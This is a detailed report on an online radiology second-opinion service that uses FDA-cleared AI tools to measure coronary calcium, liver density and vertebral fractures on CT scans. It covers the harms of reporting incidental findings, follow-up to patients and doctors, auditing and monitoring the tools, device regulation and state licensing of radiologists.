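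The evidence on vertebral fractures is less developed. Osteoporosis drugs lower the risk of new fractures in people who already have one, so a confirmed fracture is worth reporting. But that doesn't prove AI detection will help, because patients still have to see a doctor, get a prescription and keep taking the drug. *Opportunistic Identification of Vertebral Compression Fractures on CT Scans* (Bendtsen and Hitz, 2024) examines AI detection in everyday Danish care. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of such software at several British hospitals. Neither is a randomised trial of whether acting on AI findings reduces fractures.

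### Harms of reporting

Further tests are the most obvious harm. In NOTIFY-1, ten of the notified patients (11.6%) had a stress test, compared with two of the others (2.3%). These numbers are small, and invasive angiography did not increase. In AI INFORM, about 17% of each group had non-invasive heart imaging, so extra tests aren't inevitable. A sentence such as "no further heart scan is needed if you have no symptoms" may help prevent them.

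A correct finding can also lead to treatment that makes no difference to the patient. Suppose 100 people have mild calcium and a ten-year risk of 6%. Without treatment, six would have a heart attack or stroke. If a statin prevents a quarter of these events, one or two people benefit, and the other 98 or 99 take a pill for ten years with no noticeable benefit. Most tolerate it well, but some get muscle pain. Many people would choose to take a statin under these conditions and others would not, which is why the guideline allows for a discussion between doctor and patient.

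Worry seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect. Patel and Williams describe ROBINSCA, a Dutch trial that randomised 43,447 people to heart screening with a calcium scan or with ordinary risk factors. Participants with a high calcium score were slightly more anxious than others, but not enough to matter clinically. However, these people had agreed to have their hearts checked, whereas the woman only wanted to know about her cough and might open the report alone on a Friday evening.

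A customer who has paid $249 for the second opinion may still have to pay for an appointment, blood tests or a DXA scan. Some kinds of insurance may also cost more. US health insurers generally can't charge more for an existing condition, but life, disability and long-term care insurers often can. They may ask applicants about heart disease, and a signed report of "coronary artery disease" could affect the answer. Patients who plan to apply for such insurance may want to consider this before they request the analysis.

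### False reassurance

A normal result can do harm if it persuades someone to ignore a known risk. For example, a 58-year-old smoker with high cholesterol might get a calcium score of zero and decide he doesn't need the statin his doctor suggested.

In the guideline his doctor might cite to support this, Blumenthal and colleagues consider it reasonable to put off drug treatment after a score of zero and repeat the test in three to seven years, but only for people at borderline or intermediate risk who have had a calcium test. The advice excludes current smokers, people over 40 with diabetes, and those with very high cholesterol or a strong family history of early heart disease. His zero also comes from a routine chest CT, and 12 of 28 such zeros were wrong in Nanox's own comparison. Even an accurate calcium scan misses plaque that has not calcified yet.

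His report should therefore include a warning such as "No coronary calcium is visible. This scan can miss small amounts, so please do not stop or refuse treatment because of this result." For the liver, "density in the normal range" is better than "no fatty liver", since mild cases often measure above 40 HU. If the spine shows no fracture, the radiologist shouldn't call the bones strong, because many people with osteoporosis have not yet had a fracture.

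### How much to report

People who favour broad reporting point to how often opportunities are missed. Patel and Williams cite a meta-analysis in which radiologists' rate of reporting calcium on chest CT ranged from 18% to 93% across studies. They also cite a study in which 30.6% of American veterans with a calcium score above 400 on lung screening weren't taking any cholesterol-lowering drug. Ron Blankstein, one of the researchers behind AI INFORM, said in Cardiovascular Business' *Opportunistic screening with AI could be a game-changer for preventive cardiology* that even when radiologists report calcium, they often leave out the amount. Blankstein also served on the guideline's writing committee, whose members must abstain from voting on sections related to their own interests.

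In an interview with Hall (2026) in *The Move Toward More Comprehensive Screening with Computed Tomography*, David Yankelevitz, a radiologist at Mount Sinai in New York, argues that calcium, heart size, liver fat and muscle fat will predict disease better together than separately, and that one scan can provide a much fuller picture of a person. He concedes that radiologists and other doctors will need time to learn to handle so much information.

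One argument for restraint is the number of findings that reporting every case of calcium would produce. In the meta-analysis that Patel and Williams cite, 52% of people had calcium on a chest CT. Americans had about 24.5 million CT scans that covered the chest in 2023. If the same share applied to those scans, reporting every case would produce over 12 million calcium findings a year, and many of these patients would need an appointment. Doctors who receive many mild findings may give less attention to the serious ones. The American Heart Association's *Opportunistic Detection of Coronary Artery Calcium on Non-Cardiac Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) supports systematic reporting but calls for care pathways that avoid unnecessary tests.

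A finding that predicts illness should be reported only if it could also change the patient's care. People with calcium on a chest CT have about 2.6 times the risk of a major cardiovascular event, and doctors can offer them a safe, cheap drug. A measurement of muscle fat may also predict illness, but it adds little if the doctor would only recommend exercise and a better diet, since that advice hardly requires a scan.

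A second-opinion service could therefore report a finding if the radiologist has confirmed it, an accepted next step exists, and the patient isn't already being treated for it. Coronary calcium and vertebral fractures usually qualify. So does a clearly low liver density, though the benefit is less certain. A liver at 41 HU or a vertebra with 20% height loss and smooth endplates can go in the description without an instruction to see a doctor. For a patient with only months to live, coronary calcium probably doesn't belong in the impression.

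Patients should also be able to choose whether to hear about signs of disease unrelated to their question, and the service can ask them before the upload. Patients who decline the AI analysis should still understand that the radiologist will report anything dangerous.

### When the radiologist doesn't know the patient's doctor

Patel and Williams note that even within a health system, doctors may be unsure who should act on incidental calcium, particularly between hospital and primary care. This uncertainty is normal on a second-opinion platform, which may have only an e-mail address for the patient.

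The service can fix much of this at upload. It should ask for a phone number, the patient's current location, a doctor's name and contact details, and permission to send that doctor the report. Before taking payment, it should tell patients who refuse or have no doctor that they will have to arrange any follow-up themselves.

The doctor should receive a one-page letter as well as the full report. The letter should state what the radiologist found and personally confirmed, include a marked image, name the usual next step, and give a phone number for questions. This is similar to the messages tested in the Stanford trials, which contained images and the guideline's advice on statins. In NOTIFY-PICTURE, the message went to the patient's cardiologist, or to the primary care doctor if there was no cardiologist, and the patient received one at the same time.

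Sending both messages at once suits an online service, because patients usually have a right to see their report and may open it before any doctor does. The patient's copy should therefore make sense on its own.

### Urgent and routine handover

The three Nanox tools seldom produce an urgent result, but the radiologist reads the whole scan and may find something urgent. A service needs fixed rules for reporting urgent findings, such as these:

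| Result | First contact | The task is finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, such as a collapsed lung or a leaking aneurysm | Phone the patient immediately and direct them to emergency care | A doctor at the hospital confirms that they have the patient and the report |
| Serious but not immediate, such as a suspected cancer or a vertebra that a tumour may have destroyed | Phone the patient and the doctor within one working day | The doctor confirms receipt and has arranged the next test |
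| Recent vertebral fracture without warning signs | Send the report and letter within two working days | The doctor confirms receipt, or the patient has an appointment |
| Coronary calcium, low bone density or low liver density | Send the report and letter within a week | The doctor confirms receipt, or the patient has an appointment |

The age of the scan complicates urgent calls. If a six-week-old CT shows a collapsed lung, the patient may already have been treated, or may be getting worse at home. The radiologist should first ask about symptoms and earlier treatment, and should know where the patient is, because a platform's customers may be in another state or country. The radiologist should not report an emergency by sending an e-mail that invites the patient to log in.

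The danger with suspected cancer is that everyone assumes someone else is dealing with it. The first report on the physician with the kidney tumour left further tests to his doctors' judgement. A clearer report would have specified a CT with contrast agent and a deadline, and a phone call could have established who would order it.

For routine results, the service should not assume that a delivered report has been read. An e-mail system can record that a message arrived, and sometimes that somebody opened it, but not whether a doctor read it. At the Dutch university hospital mentioned earlier, clinicians left more than one in ten second-opinion reports unread, even though they had access to the hospital's own system. The letter can include a link or reply form for the doctor's practice to confirm that it has the report and will contact the patient.

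If no answer comes within two weeks, someone at the service should phone the practice, and then the patient. After a third failed attempt, the service can reasonably send the patient a final message with the findings, the recommended appointment and a clear statement that no doctor has confirmed receipt. The service should record the date of each attempt and the name of the person who made it.

Telling a patient to "consult your physician" is not enough if she has no doctor. The service can help her find a primary care clinic, give her the letter to take along, and offer a short call with the radiologist. A telehealth doctor could also order the blood tests and discuss a statin, though someone would still have to check her cholesterol a few months later. If the service employs that doctor, it earns money from following up its own findings, so the patient should be free to go elsewhere and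 know that she can.

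## Monitoring the service

A radiologist who reviews one scan at a time can't see that the liver tool is flagging twice as many patients as it did last month. Someone has to test each tool before launch and then keep checking its results across many patients.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first guidance on imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the version put to the ACR's council, advises practices to test tools locally, monitor them continuously and decide who can switch them off. The adopted wording may differ in places.

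### Testing before launch

The college advises practices to agree on acceptable performance before they run the test. Otherwise, a disappointing result can tempt them to lower the standard.

The test needs scans that come from the service's own customers and have a trustworthy reference result. For calcium, this could be the score from a gated scan of the same patient, and for bone density, a DXA result from about the same time. Few patients have had the matching examination as well as the CT, so radiologists will have to provide most reference results by measuring the scans without seeing the AI output. The scans should also be new, because Nanox may have used USARAD's older scans in its own tests.

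An AI tool can be accurate on average but less accurate on some types of scan. The aortic tool that Rao and colleagues tested met the 2 mm limit they had set for its average error, but the error was 3.1 mm on the 15 scans with a tube voltage below 100 kilovolts. It was also larger with contrast agent (1.9 mm) than without (1.3 mm). At a hospital that often uses low voltages, the tool would therefore be less accurate than the average suggests.

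For the liver tool, covering every combination of four scanner manufacturers, three age groups and scans with or without contrast agent takes 720 scans, at 30 for each of the 24 combinations. Even 30 scans give only a rough estimate of how often the software agrees with the radiologists. If it agrees on 27 of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

A hospital only has to test the software on its own scanners, but a second-opinion service receives scans from wherever its customers had them, and a new type of scanner may appear a year after launch. The service can test the common scanner types first and treat the others as provisional. For those, the radiologist would remeasure every result until, say, 30 measurements have agreed with the software's within a fixed limit.

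*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) describes a gradual introduction, with a limited trial between testing on old scans and full deployment. During such a trial, the service could run the tools on new uploads for a month without putting the results into reports. Staff should also deliberately submit some awkward cases, such as a patient with a stent, a scan with slices that are too thick and an interrupted upload. They can then follow each case to the draft report and check that none appears there as a calcium score of zero.

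### What to log

After launch, the service should count scans by outcome at each step, separately for each tool. A quarter's log for the liver tool might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Step | Scans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 400 | |
| Refused or failed | 40 | 10% of scans received |
| Analysed | 360 | 90% of scans received |
| Flagged as low density | 90 | 25% of scans analysed |
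| Flag accepted | 63 | 70% of flags |
| Flag corrected | 9 | 10% of flags |
| Flag rejected | 18 | 20% of flags |

More refusals often mean that the uploads have changed, for example because a large hospital now exports only thick slices. If radiologists make more corrections, the software may have begun to place its regions badly. The log should also record normal results that the radiologist overruled, since these are the software's known misses.

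The service should be able to break these numbers down by software version and by radiologist. Under the resolution put to the council, practices should log accepted, rejected and overridden outputs in a standard form. An apparently earlier draft from the American College of Radiology only suggested that practices could track overrides to find tools that perform badly or users who need training.

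One quarter provides too little data to judge an individual radiologist. If 20 radiologists share 90 flags in a quarter, each sees four or five. At an average acceptance rate of 70%, a careful radiologist has about a one-in-six chance of accepting five flags in a row. A year's data would be a better basis for discussing someone's reviewing.

### When acceptance rises from 70% to 88%

If the share of accepted flags rises from 70% to 88% over a year, much as it did in the embolism study, the software may have improved, the patients may have changed, or the radiologists may have started checking less carefully.

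A blind re-reading like the one the embolism study would have needed can distinguish between these explanations. The sample should also include unflagged scans, because they help show how common the disease is. The table shows what readers might find under each explanation, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | True findings per 100 flags | False findings accepted per 100 flags | Share of all patients with the disease |
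|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 70 | 2 | 20% |
| After, with better software | 88 | 1 | 20% |
| After, with sicker patients | 88 | 1 | 44% |
| After, with less careful checking | 70 | 18 | 20% |

Of the three cases, only less careful checking lets many more false findings through. In the other two, the AI's flags are right more often, and the share of patients with the disease shows why.

The disease would have to become more than twice as common for a change in patient mix alone to raise the share of true flags from 70% to 88%. This assumes, as the table does, that the tool detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags just under 10% of healthy patients. Such a change could happen if a diabetes clinic started sending its patients to the service, but ordinary variation probably wouldn't cause it.

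About 100 flagged scans from each period should be enough to detect this difference, because the margin of error on the 18-point rise would be about 11 points. With 30 scans from each period, it would be about 20 points, so the re-reading could easily miss a real change.

Changing a setting can also raise the share of flags that radiologists accept. If a service treats HealthCCSng's "medium" and "high" scores as flags and raises the lower limit of "medium", the remaining flags will be the more obvious cases. Radiologists will accept a larger share of them, but more patients with coronary calcium will go unflagged.

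### Auditing scans that the software did not flag

If the software and the radiologist both overlook a fracture, the log records a normal result that nobody disputed. The only way to find such cases is to reread some of the scans that the software did not flag.

A clean audit doesn't prove that there are no misses, but it does limit how common they can be. If a fraction p of the unflagged scans contain missed disease, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n scans is

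(1 − p)ⁿ

If the miss rate is 1%, the probability of finding no misses in 300 scans is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The probability is even lower if the miss rate is higher. So if an audit of 300 scans shows no misses, the service can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%.

If an audit of n scans finds no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty scans with no misses give a limit of 5%, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000. A single miss in 300 scans raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

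The 1% is a share of unflagged scans, not of sick patients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a vertebral fracture, and the tool flags 60 people, including 10 of the 20. It has missed half of the fractures, but those 10 make up only about 1% of the 940 unflagged scans. For a rare disease, the service also needs to test the tool on a collection of known cases.

The auditor should note whether the original radiologist had reported the disease anyway. If so, the software failed but the patient still got the right result. Each tool and software version needs its own sample, and the auditor should look at refused scans separately. An audit of 300 scans at five minutes each takes 25 hours, which is practical once or twice a year but not every week.

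Even a careful auditor can't find plaque that motion has blurred out of the image. If some patients later have a gated scan or a DXA, the service can ask for the results and compare them with its own.

A cheaper method is to have a program compare each AI output with the signed report, as the American College of Radiology's monitoring registry, Assess-AI, does. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts the finding from the report, for example whether the radiologist described bleeding. The college calls this answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated it, and acknowledges that language models can make things up.

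This method is weaker for opportunistic findings. A report that doesn't mention the coronary arteries can't show whether the calcium score was right. And if the radiologist saw the AI output before writing the report and accepted it carelessly, the software looks more accurate than it is.

Automated reading of reports has had mixed results, even for a finding that reports usually mention. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used language models to read 29,766 head CT reports and check a triage tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. The best models scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better, but the service should still have a person check a sample of their answers.

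### Drift and software updates

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy that can happen even if nobody changes the software, because the scans change. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* mentions new scanners, altered protocols and different patients as causes.

In a recall notice published by the FDA, Siemens warned that a new image correction on its CT scanners could slightly alter the HU values of some tissues, and that any quantitative use would need recalibration. If a change like this lowered liver readings by 5 HU, a liver that used to measure 43 HU would measure 38 HU, and the software would flag it even though the patient had not changed.

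A simple way to detect such a shift is to track the monthly median liver density for each type of scanner, using only scans without contrast agent. If the median falls from 58 to 53 HU on one type and stays the same on the others, someone should look at the images. The spleen is a useful comparison because it doesn't normally store fat. If it has darkened by the same amount as the liver, the scanner is the likely cause, but if only the liver has darkened, the patients may really have more liver fat.

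A software update can suddenly change a service's statistics. For example, a change to HealthCCSng moved scores of zero out of the "low" category. By the radiologists' categories in Nanox's test, 59% of the scans would have been "low" under the old scheme and 19% under the new one. A service that tracked only the share of scans in the "low" category would see a large drop even if its patients' arteries had not changed.

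To check updates, the service should keep a fixed set of test scans with known answers, along with the current version's results on them. It runs each new version on the same scans, and a radiologist reviews every case whose category changes. The developer should not receive these scans for training, because that would make the test too easy. The American College of Radiology also wants manufacturers to tell customers before releasing a new version, and practices to retrain their radiologists after each one. Audit counts restart with each version, because 300 clean scans from the old version don't show how often the new one misses disease.

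### When to suspend a tool

The resolution leaves each practice to decide who has the authority to take a tool offline. Its examples of stop rules, such as a persistently high rate of overridden results, concern children, so a service for adults has to write its own. Those rules might look like this.

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A result appears under the wrong patient's name | Stop all the tools immediately |
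| A refused or failed scan appears as zero or normal | Stop that tool immediately |
| The software version has changed without notice | Stop the tool until it passes the fixed test |
| Density readings have shifted on one type of scanner | Stop the tool for that scanner and remeasure recent results |
| The acceptance rate has moved outside its usual range | Keep the tool running and reread a sample within two weeks |

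Patients lose little when the AI analysis is suspended, because the radiologists can still give ordinary second opinions. The service should tell customers before they pay that the AI analysis is unavailable.

Correcting reports that have already gone out is the harder job. If the log contains the software version, scanner and series for every result, staff can find the affected patients in an afternoon. The correction also has to reach each patient's doctor, because a patient may have started a statin based on a wrong calcium score.

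### Incident reports and recalls

When a radiologist finds a serious or repeated error, the service should report it to the manufacturer with the software version, the series, the wrong output and the correct value. In its clearance letter for HealthCCSng, the FDA reminds Nanox that manufacturers must report adverse events related to their devices, which Nanox can only do if it hears about them. The service can also contact the FDA directly, which is sensible when the service and the manufacturer belong to the same company.

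Past recalls of CT software show which errors to check for. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Software for Vitrea, Vitrea fX, and Vitrea Enterprise* (2012) concerns a program that radiologists used for calcium scoring and other tasks. The manufacturer, Vital Images, found two potential errors in the scores when users reopened saved results. Checking scores only when they first appeared would not have caught these errors, so a service should also save a few results, reopen them and compare the scores with the originals.

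FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Ingenuity Core* (2018) describes an error in the text of the calcium report on some Philips scanners. The report printed several interpretations of the amount of plaque as if they all applied to the same patient. Philips wrote to customers in June 2017 and told them to rely on the score instead, but it announced the software fix only in July 2018, so radiologists had to remember to ignore that text for 13 months.

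A third fault may cause a GE program for viewing and processing scans to open the previous patient's examination without warning, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2026). GE wrote to customers in May 2026, and they can keep using the software if they check the patient's name, number and date of birth each time. US recalls are often corrections like this one, in which the product stays in use.

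Simple measurements can go wrong too. According to the FDA, Siemens told customers in 2016 that one of its programs overestimated liver and prostate volumes. Health Canada published a recall of InteleShare, an image viewer whose ruler could give wrong lengths on rotated images. A radiologist who remeasures a doubtful AI result with a faulty tool could replace a correct number with a wrong one.

None of these notices involves the three Nanox tools, and none describes a neural network that misread an image. The absence of such reports may be partly because these errors are hard to recognise as device faults. When software marks valve calcium as coronary calcium, the radiologist corrects it and moves on. A patient with a false score of zero may never find out. A lack of recalls is therefore weak evidence that a tool is accurate.

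### Registries and accreditation

A single service can't easily tell whether a rejection rate of 20% is normal. The Assess-AI registry is meant to help by comparing a site's results with national figures and similar facilities. The fee ranges from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, and new participants pay $500 to register. Radiology Business reported that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were preparing to join.

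The registry would be of limited use to Second Opinions for now. The uses listed in the college's 2026 announcement include bleeding in the skull, pulmonary embolism and neck fractures, but not coronary calcium, bone density or liver fat. The college is working on further uses, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

The American College of Radiology also runs ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for practices that use AI responsibly. Its guidance covers a governance group, a list of all AI tools with their versions, local testing and monitoring for drift. These requirements are sensible, but meeting them doesn't show that a practice has a low error rate. The college's council approved the development of full accreditation in May 2026, but it is still some way off. Tessa Cook, who chaired the committee that wrote the practice parameter, told AuntMinnie that "you don't just build accreditation overnight".

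European radiologists are discussing similar questions. The European Society of Radiology's congress programme, *The AI Theatre*, lists a talk on Assess-AI and a discussion called "How will we actually set up and manage surveillance?" In England, NICE has taken a more concrete step by requesting data on failed analyses of spine scans, but the request is addressed to the companies and doesn't give a second-opinion service a benchmark.

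### One owner for the software and the service

Nanox owns both the developer of the three tools and USARAD, whose radiologists review the results. USARAD also supplied scans for the calcium tool's validation, as did Intermountain Healthcare and Northwell Health in the US and Clalit in Israel.

USARAD supplied scans for the validation, but three US radiologists decided what the scans showed, so USARAD's involvement doesn't show that the validation was wrong. Its scans may have made the test more realistic for its customers. But the published results don't separate the four sources, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tool did equally well on scans from each. It is also unclear whether any of the three radiologists worked for USARAD.

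The more important conflict of interest arises after launch. If USARAD's audit finds that a tool misses too many fractures, suspending it hurts the parent company's sales. The service also has a reason not to look for a competitor's tool, even if one might suit the customers' scans better. An advantage of common ownership is that the radiologists can report faults directly to the people who wrote the software.

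The American College of Radiology expects members of a governance group to be impartial, and would keep a developer out of discussions about its own product. A service owned by the developer can't fully separate governance from the developer. It could still appoint a physician from outside the company, give that person the power to suspend a tool, and make sure nobody who reviews results earns more when the software sells well.

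An outside audit would be more informative if the auditor chose the scans, because a company that selects its own sample can unintentionally leave out the difficult hospitals. The auditor should have access to the full log, including refused scans and rejected outputs, and draw random samples of flagged and unflagged scans for review by radiologists with no connection to Nanox. The contract should also allow the auditor to publish the results by scanner and software version, even if they are unfavourable.

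## Licences, device rules and legal responsibility

If an audit finds that a patient received a wrong result, up to four parties may be held responsible. In the US, the FDA regulates the software, state medical boards license the physicians, and courts decide who compensates an injured patient.

| Party | Mainly answers for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Design, testing, truthful labelling and fault reports | An update miscounts calcium and the maker doesn't warn its customers |
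| Reading service | Suitable scans, licensed readers, data security and delivery | The service runs the bone tool on a scan outside its limits |
| Reviewing radiologist | The signed report, including every AI result in it | The radiologist approves a score that includes valve calcium |
| Treating doctor | Tests and treatment after receiving the report | The doctor reads about a recent fracture and does nothing |

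These responsibilities overlap. If the 66-year-old woman's score of 130 had gone out uncorrected, the radiologist would have signed a wrong result. The patient's lawyer might also have asked why the software included a valve in the score and whether the service gave the radiologist enough time to notice the error.

### What 510(k) clearance establishes

In a 510(k) review, the FDA compares a new device with a predicate, a similar device already on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If the new device works differently, the manufacturer has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

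The predicate can examine a different organ. According to the FDA summary for HealthFLD, Nanox compared its liver tool with HealthOST, its bone tool. Both average the HU values in a region that the software selects. Nanox argued that measuring a liver instead of a vertebra raised no different questions of safety, and the FDA accepted the comparison. The predicate for the current HealthCCSng was its 2021 version.

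Clearance therefore supports only the claim that the software measures density or calcium about as well as radiologists do on the same images. Nanox did not have to show that patients who receive the results live longer or have fewer fractures.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker lead, the US Supreme Court found that 510(k) review focused on equivalence more than safety, and that clearance did not protect the manufacturer from the patient's claims under state law. A patient harmed by a badly designed calcium tool could therefore probably still sue its maker.

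Companies can accurately call these tools "FDA-cleared" but not "FDA-approved". In its letter for HealthCCSng, the FDA refers Nanox to a federal rule against using a 510(k) clearance to suggest official approval.

The FDA cleared all three for prescription use, so a licensed practitioner has to use them or order their use. HealthCCSng is intended for radiologists and other clinicians who interpret scans. A website that sent the software's score straight to patients would be outside the clearance. A service therefore has to involve a physician, whether or not it advertises the review.

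### "Early detection" and other claims

A device's marketing helps to define its intended use in law. If a manufacturer promotes a tool for a use beyond its clearance, the FDA can demand a new clearance. The first claim in the table comes from the 2024 launch announcement in Imaging Technology News. The others come from Nanox's *Generate Return-On-Investment While Patients Receive Better Healthcare*, a web page for potential customers.

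| Claim | What the FDA cleared | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The tools promote "early detection of chronic conditions" | Measurements for a clinician to interpret | Loose |
| HealthOST measures "bone mineral density" | Average HU inside the vertebrae | Fair, though HU is not the unit that DXA reports |
| HealthFLD's "key health condition" is fatty liver disease, including its inflamed form, MASH | Liver density, but not diagnosis or risk assessment of fatty liver disease | Poor |
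| Insurers can use the findings for "risk adjustment" | Calcium results, but not for stand-alone risk attribution | Acceptable only if a clinician confirms the finding |

"Early detection" is easiest to defend for coronary calcium, which can appear years before a heart attack. It suits a vertebral fracture less well, because the bone has already collapsed. For the liver, the phrase comes close to claiming the diagnosis that the clearance excludes. "Measures liver density, which can be low in fatty liver disease" would be safer, and the launch announcement uses similar wording further down.

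The phrase also suggests that patients benefit from finding out early. In support, Nanox cites a figure from Corewell Health, where the calcium tool identified nearly 4,000 new patients in 2023, compared with 268 who had calcium reported in the previous two years. The figure doesn't show how many of the new patients needed treatment or avoided a heart attack.

Risk adjustment needs particular care because some American health plans receive more money for members with more recorded illness. A new finding can therefore increase the insurer's income even if the patient's treatment doesn't change.

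### Three official classes for bone software

The FDA has a separate class for software that looks for low bone density on images taken for another reason. Its record for HealthOST lists the product as a CT X-ray system, the same class as HealthCCSng and HealthFLD, although HealthOST seems to fit the bone density class. Similar bone tools can therefore have different official descriptions.

| Tool | Official class | What it does | Stated limit |
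|---|---|---|---|
| HealthOST | CT X-ray system | Measures vertebral height and HU on CT | Supports clinicians in assessing spinal disease |
| OsteoSight | Opportunistic evaluation of low bone density | Estimates hip density from an ordinary X-ray | Cannot rule out low density |
| Bunkerhill BMD | Bone densitometer | Estimates from CT the density that DXA would measure | Does not replace DXA |

Under FDA's *Product Classification*, no tool in the opportunistic class can be used to rule out low bone density. According to the OsteoSight summary (FDA, 2025), the software produces a report only if its estimate is below a threshold. A missing report may therefore mean that the estimate was above the threshold or that the software could not produce one, and the manufacturer warns doctors not to treat it as a negative finding.

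HealthOST's indications contain no such warning, so a second-opinion service should add one.

The Bunkerhill tool is closer to HealthOST because it also works on CT. According to Innolitics, the tool was cleared in April 2025 for adults aged 30 and over. Its maker says it estimates a DXA result, whereas HealthOST reports Hounsfield units, so the two tools need different evidence. A buyer can't tell from the class name which tool is more accurate.

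### What changed at the FDA in 2026

An FDA order on machine-learning software that measures features of medical images took effect on 17 June 2026. It covers software with a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance on certain changes. The manufacturer can then make those changes without submitting a new 510(k) for each one.

The Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) requires manufacturers to test the software on data they did not use for training, with enough cases from important subgroups to calculate a confidence interval for each. The labelling must describe when the software may fail, list earlier versions and explain how users will learn about changes.

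Rules like these would help with several problems in the Nanox summaries, such as the missing accuracy figure for 5 mm slices. However, the three tools belong to a different class, and HealthOST's record shows no authorised change plan. In February 2023, the FDA had already created the class that the order covers, for a Caption Health program that estimates how well the heart pumps. It has now written that class into the regulations.

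In October 2025, the FDA received a petition to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* says these included triage software, diagnostic software for suspected cancer and medical image analysers. The agency received more than 45 comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, and denied the petition on 1 April 2026.

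Harrison.ai, a developer of radiology AI, filed the petition, which did not cover the class that includes the Nanox tools. Its arguments are still relevant to physician approval, because the company claimed that radiologists readily notice changes that affect a device's safety. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA rejected this claim. A radiologist often doesn't know whether a patient has the disease until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis.

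The FDA also looked at all its clearances over several years for one type of detection or diagnostic software. It had put every application on hold at some point, always partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for a similar product. This is good evidence that FDA review catches problems that experienced companies miss, at least for this type of software.

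FDA guidance issued on 6 January 2026 loosens the rules for some decision-support programs if clinicians can check the basis of their recommendations. Software that analyses medical images is still a device, according to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The rules may differ for a program that only summarises a radiologist's written findings. The FDA could therefore review the program a service uses to measure the liver but not the one it uses to edit the report.

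Software that drafts whole reports from images raises harder regulatory questions. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper describes a possible "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current requirements.

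In November, Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had given its report-drafting software a breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*). The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority in the review, but does not permit it to sell the product.

### A licence where the patient is

An American radiologist normally needs a medical licence in the state where the patient is located. A radiologist in Florida who reads a scan for a patient in Idaho needs an Idaho licence or an exemption, even if the scanner was in Florida.

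Some services try to avoid this by calling their opinions educational. Kerbside Health's *Consent for Telemedicine Services* (2025) describes its virtual second opinions as informational and says they create no physician-patient relationship. The law firm Foley & Lardner considers this argument weak. Its *Understanding the Legal Pitfalls of Virtual Second Opinions* (2025) says the exemptions for education generally cover lectures, demonstrations and general articles, while a paid report that discusses one patient's records and suggests a diagnosis is very likely the practice of medicine.

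The leading case is *Smith v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2010). A pathologist in Washington state diagnosed a patient in Idaho without an Idaho licence, and her work did not qualify for Idaho's consultation exemption. The federal court held that she had practised medicine unlawfully. Radiologists, like pathologists, often diagnose patients they never meet, so her situation closely resembles that of a teleradiologist.

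Most of the risk falls on the individual physician. Unlicensed practice is a crime in most states, and a malpractice insurer may refuse to pay claims arising from it. Discipline in one state can also lead to discipline in every other state where the physician is licensed.

Nearly every state exempts consultations between physicians, but the details vary. California exempts an outside practitioner who consults with a practitioner licensed in California. Arkansas exempts specialists who provide only episodic consultations. Alabama exempts physicians who treat patients there on fewer than 10 days a year or treat fewer than 10 patients, according to a comparison of permanent telemedicine rules by the Montana Department of Labor and Industry (2025).

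The California exemption would not cover a reading for a patient who uploads a scan without involving a doctor. In Arkansas, a single reading of this kind might count as episodic, but a service that regularly advertises to patients there would have a weaker case.

The number of states that allow direct second opinions is uncertain. Purview's *Unraveling Cross-State Licensure For Second Opinions*, an undated page by a company that sells second-opinion software, lists 15 states and territories that specifically allow an outside physician to advise a patient directly, 35 that allow this together with a local physician, 4 that prohibit it and 15 with no clear rule. The 35 presumably include the first 15, because the total would otherwise be 69, more than the number of US states and territories. A page by the allergy specialists' association AAAAI lists only 29 states with licensing or consultation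 exceptions. A service should check the current rule in each state. CCHP's *Professional Requirements* is a useful starting point.

Hospitals adapt their services to these differences. Weill Cornell Medicine does not offer its neurosurgeons' online second opinions to patients in eight states, including Michigan and Maryland. At Moffitt Cancer Center, the patient asks the treating physician to arrange the online consultation. This makes it easier to qualify for a consultation exemption and means a doctor is already waiting for the result.

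A service that sells directly to patients can instead give each scan to a radiologist licensed in the patient's state. If all 20 or so of USARAD's radiologists were to read for patients in all 50 states, they would need about 1,000 licences between them. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact makes these licences quicker to obtain, but physicians still need, and pay for, a separate one in each state. The commission that runs the compact lists 46 member jurisdictions, including 44 states (IMLCC, 2026).

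In December 2023, physicians challenged New Jersey's licensing rules in court, partly because of the cost of keeping a licence there for only a few patients. The malpractice insurer MICA noted that a ruling could have national implications.

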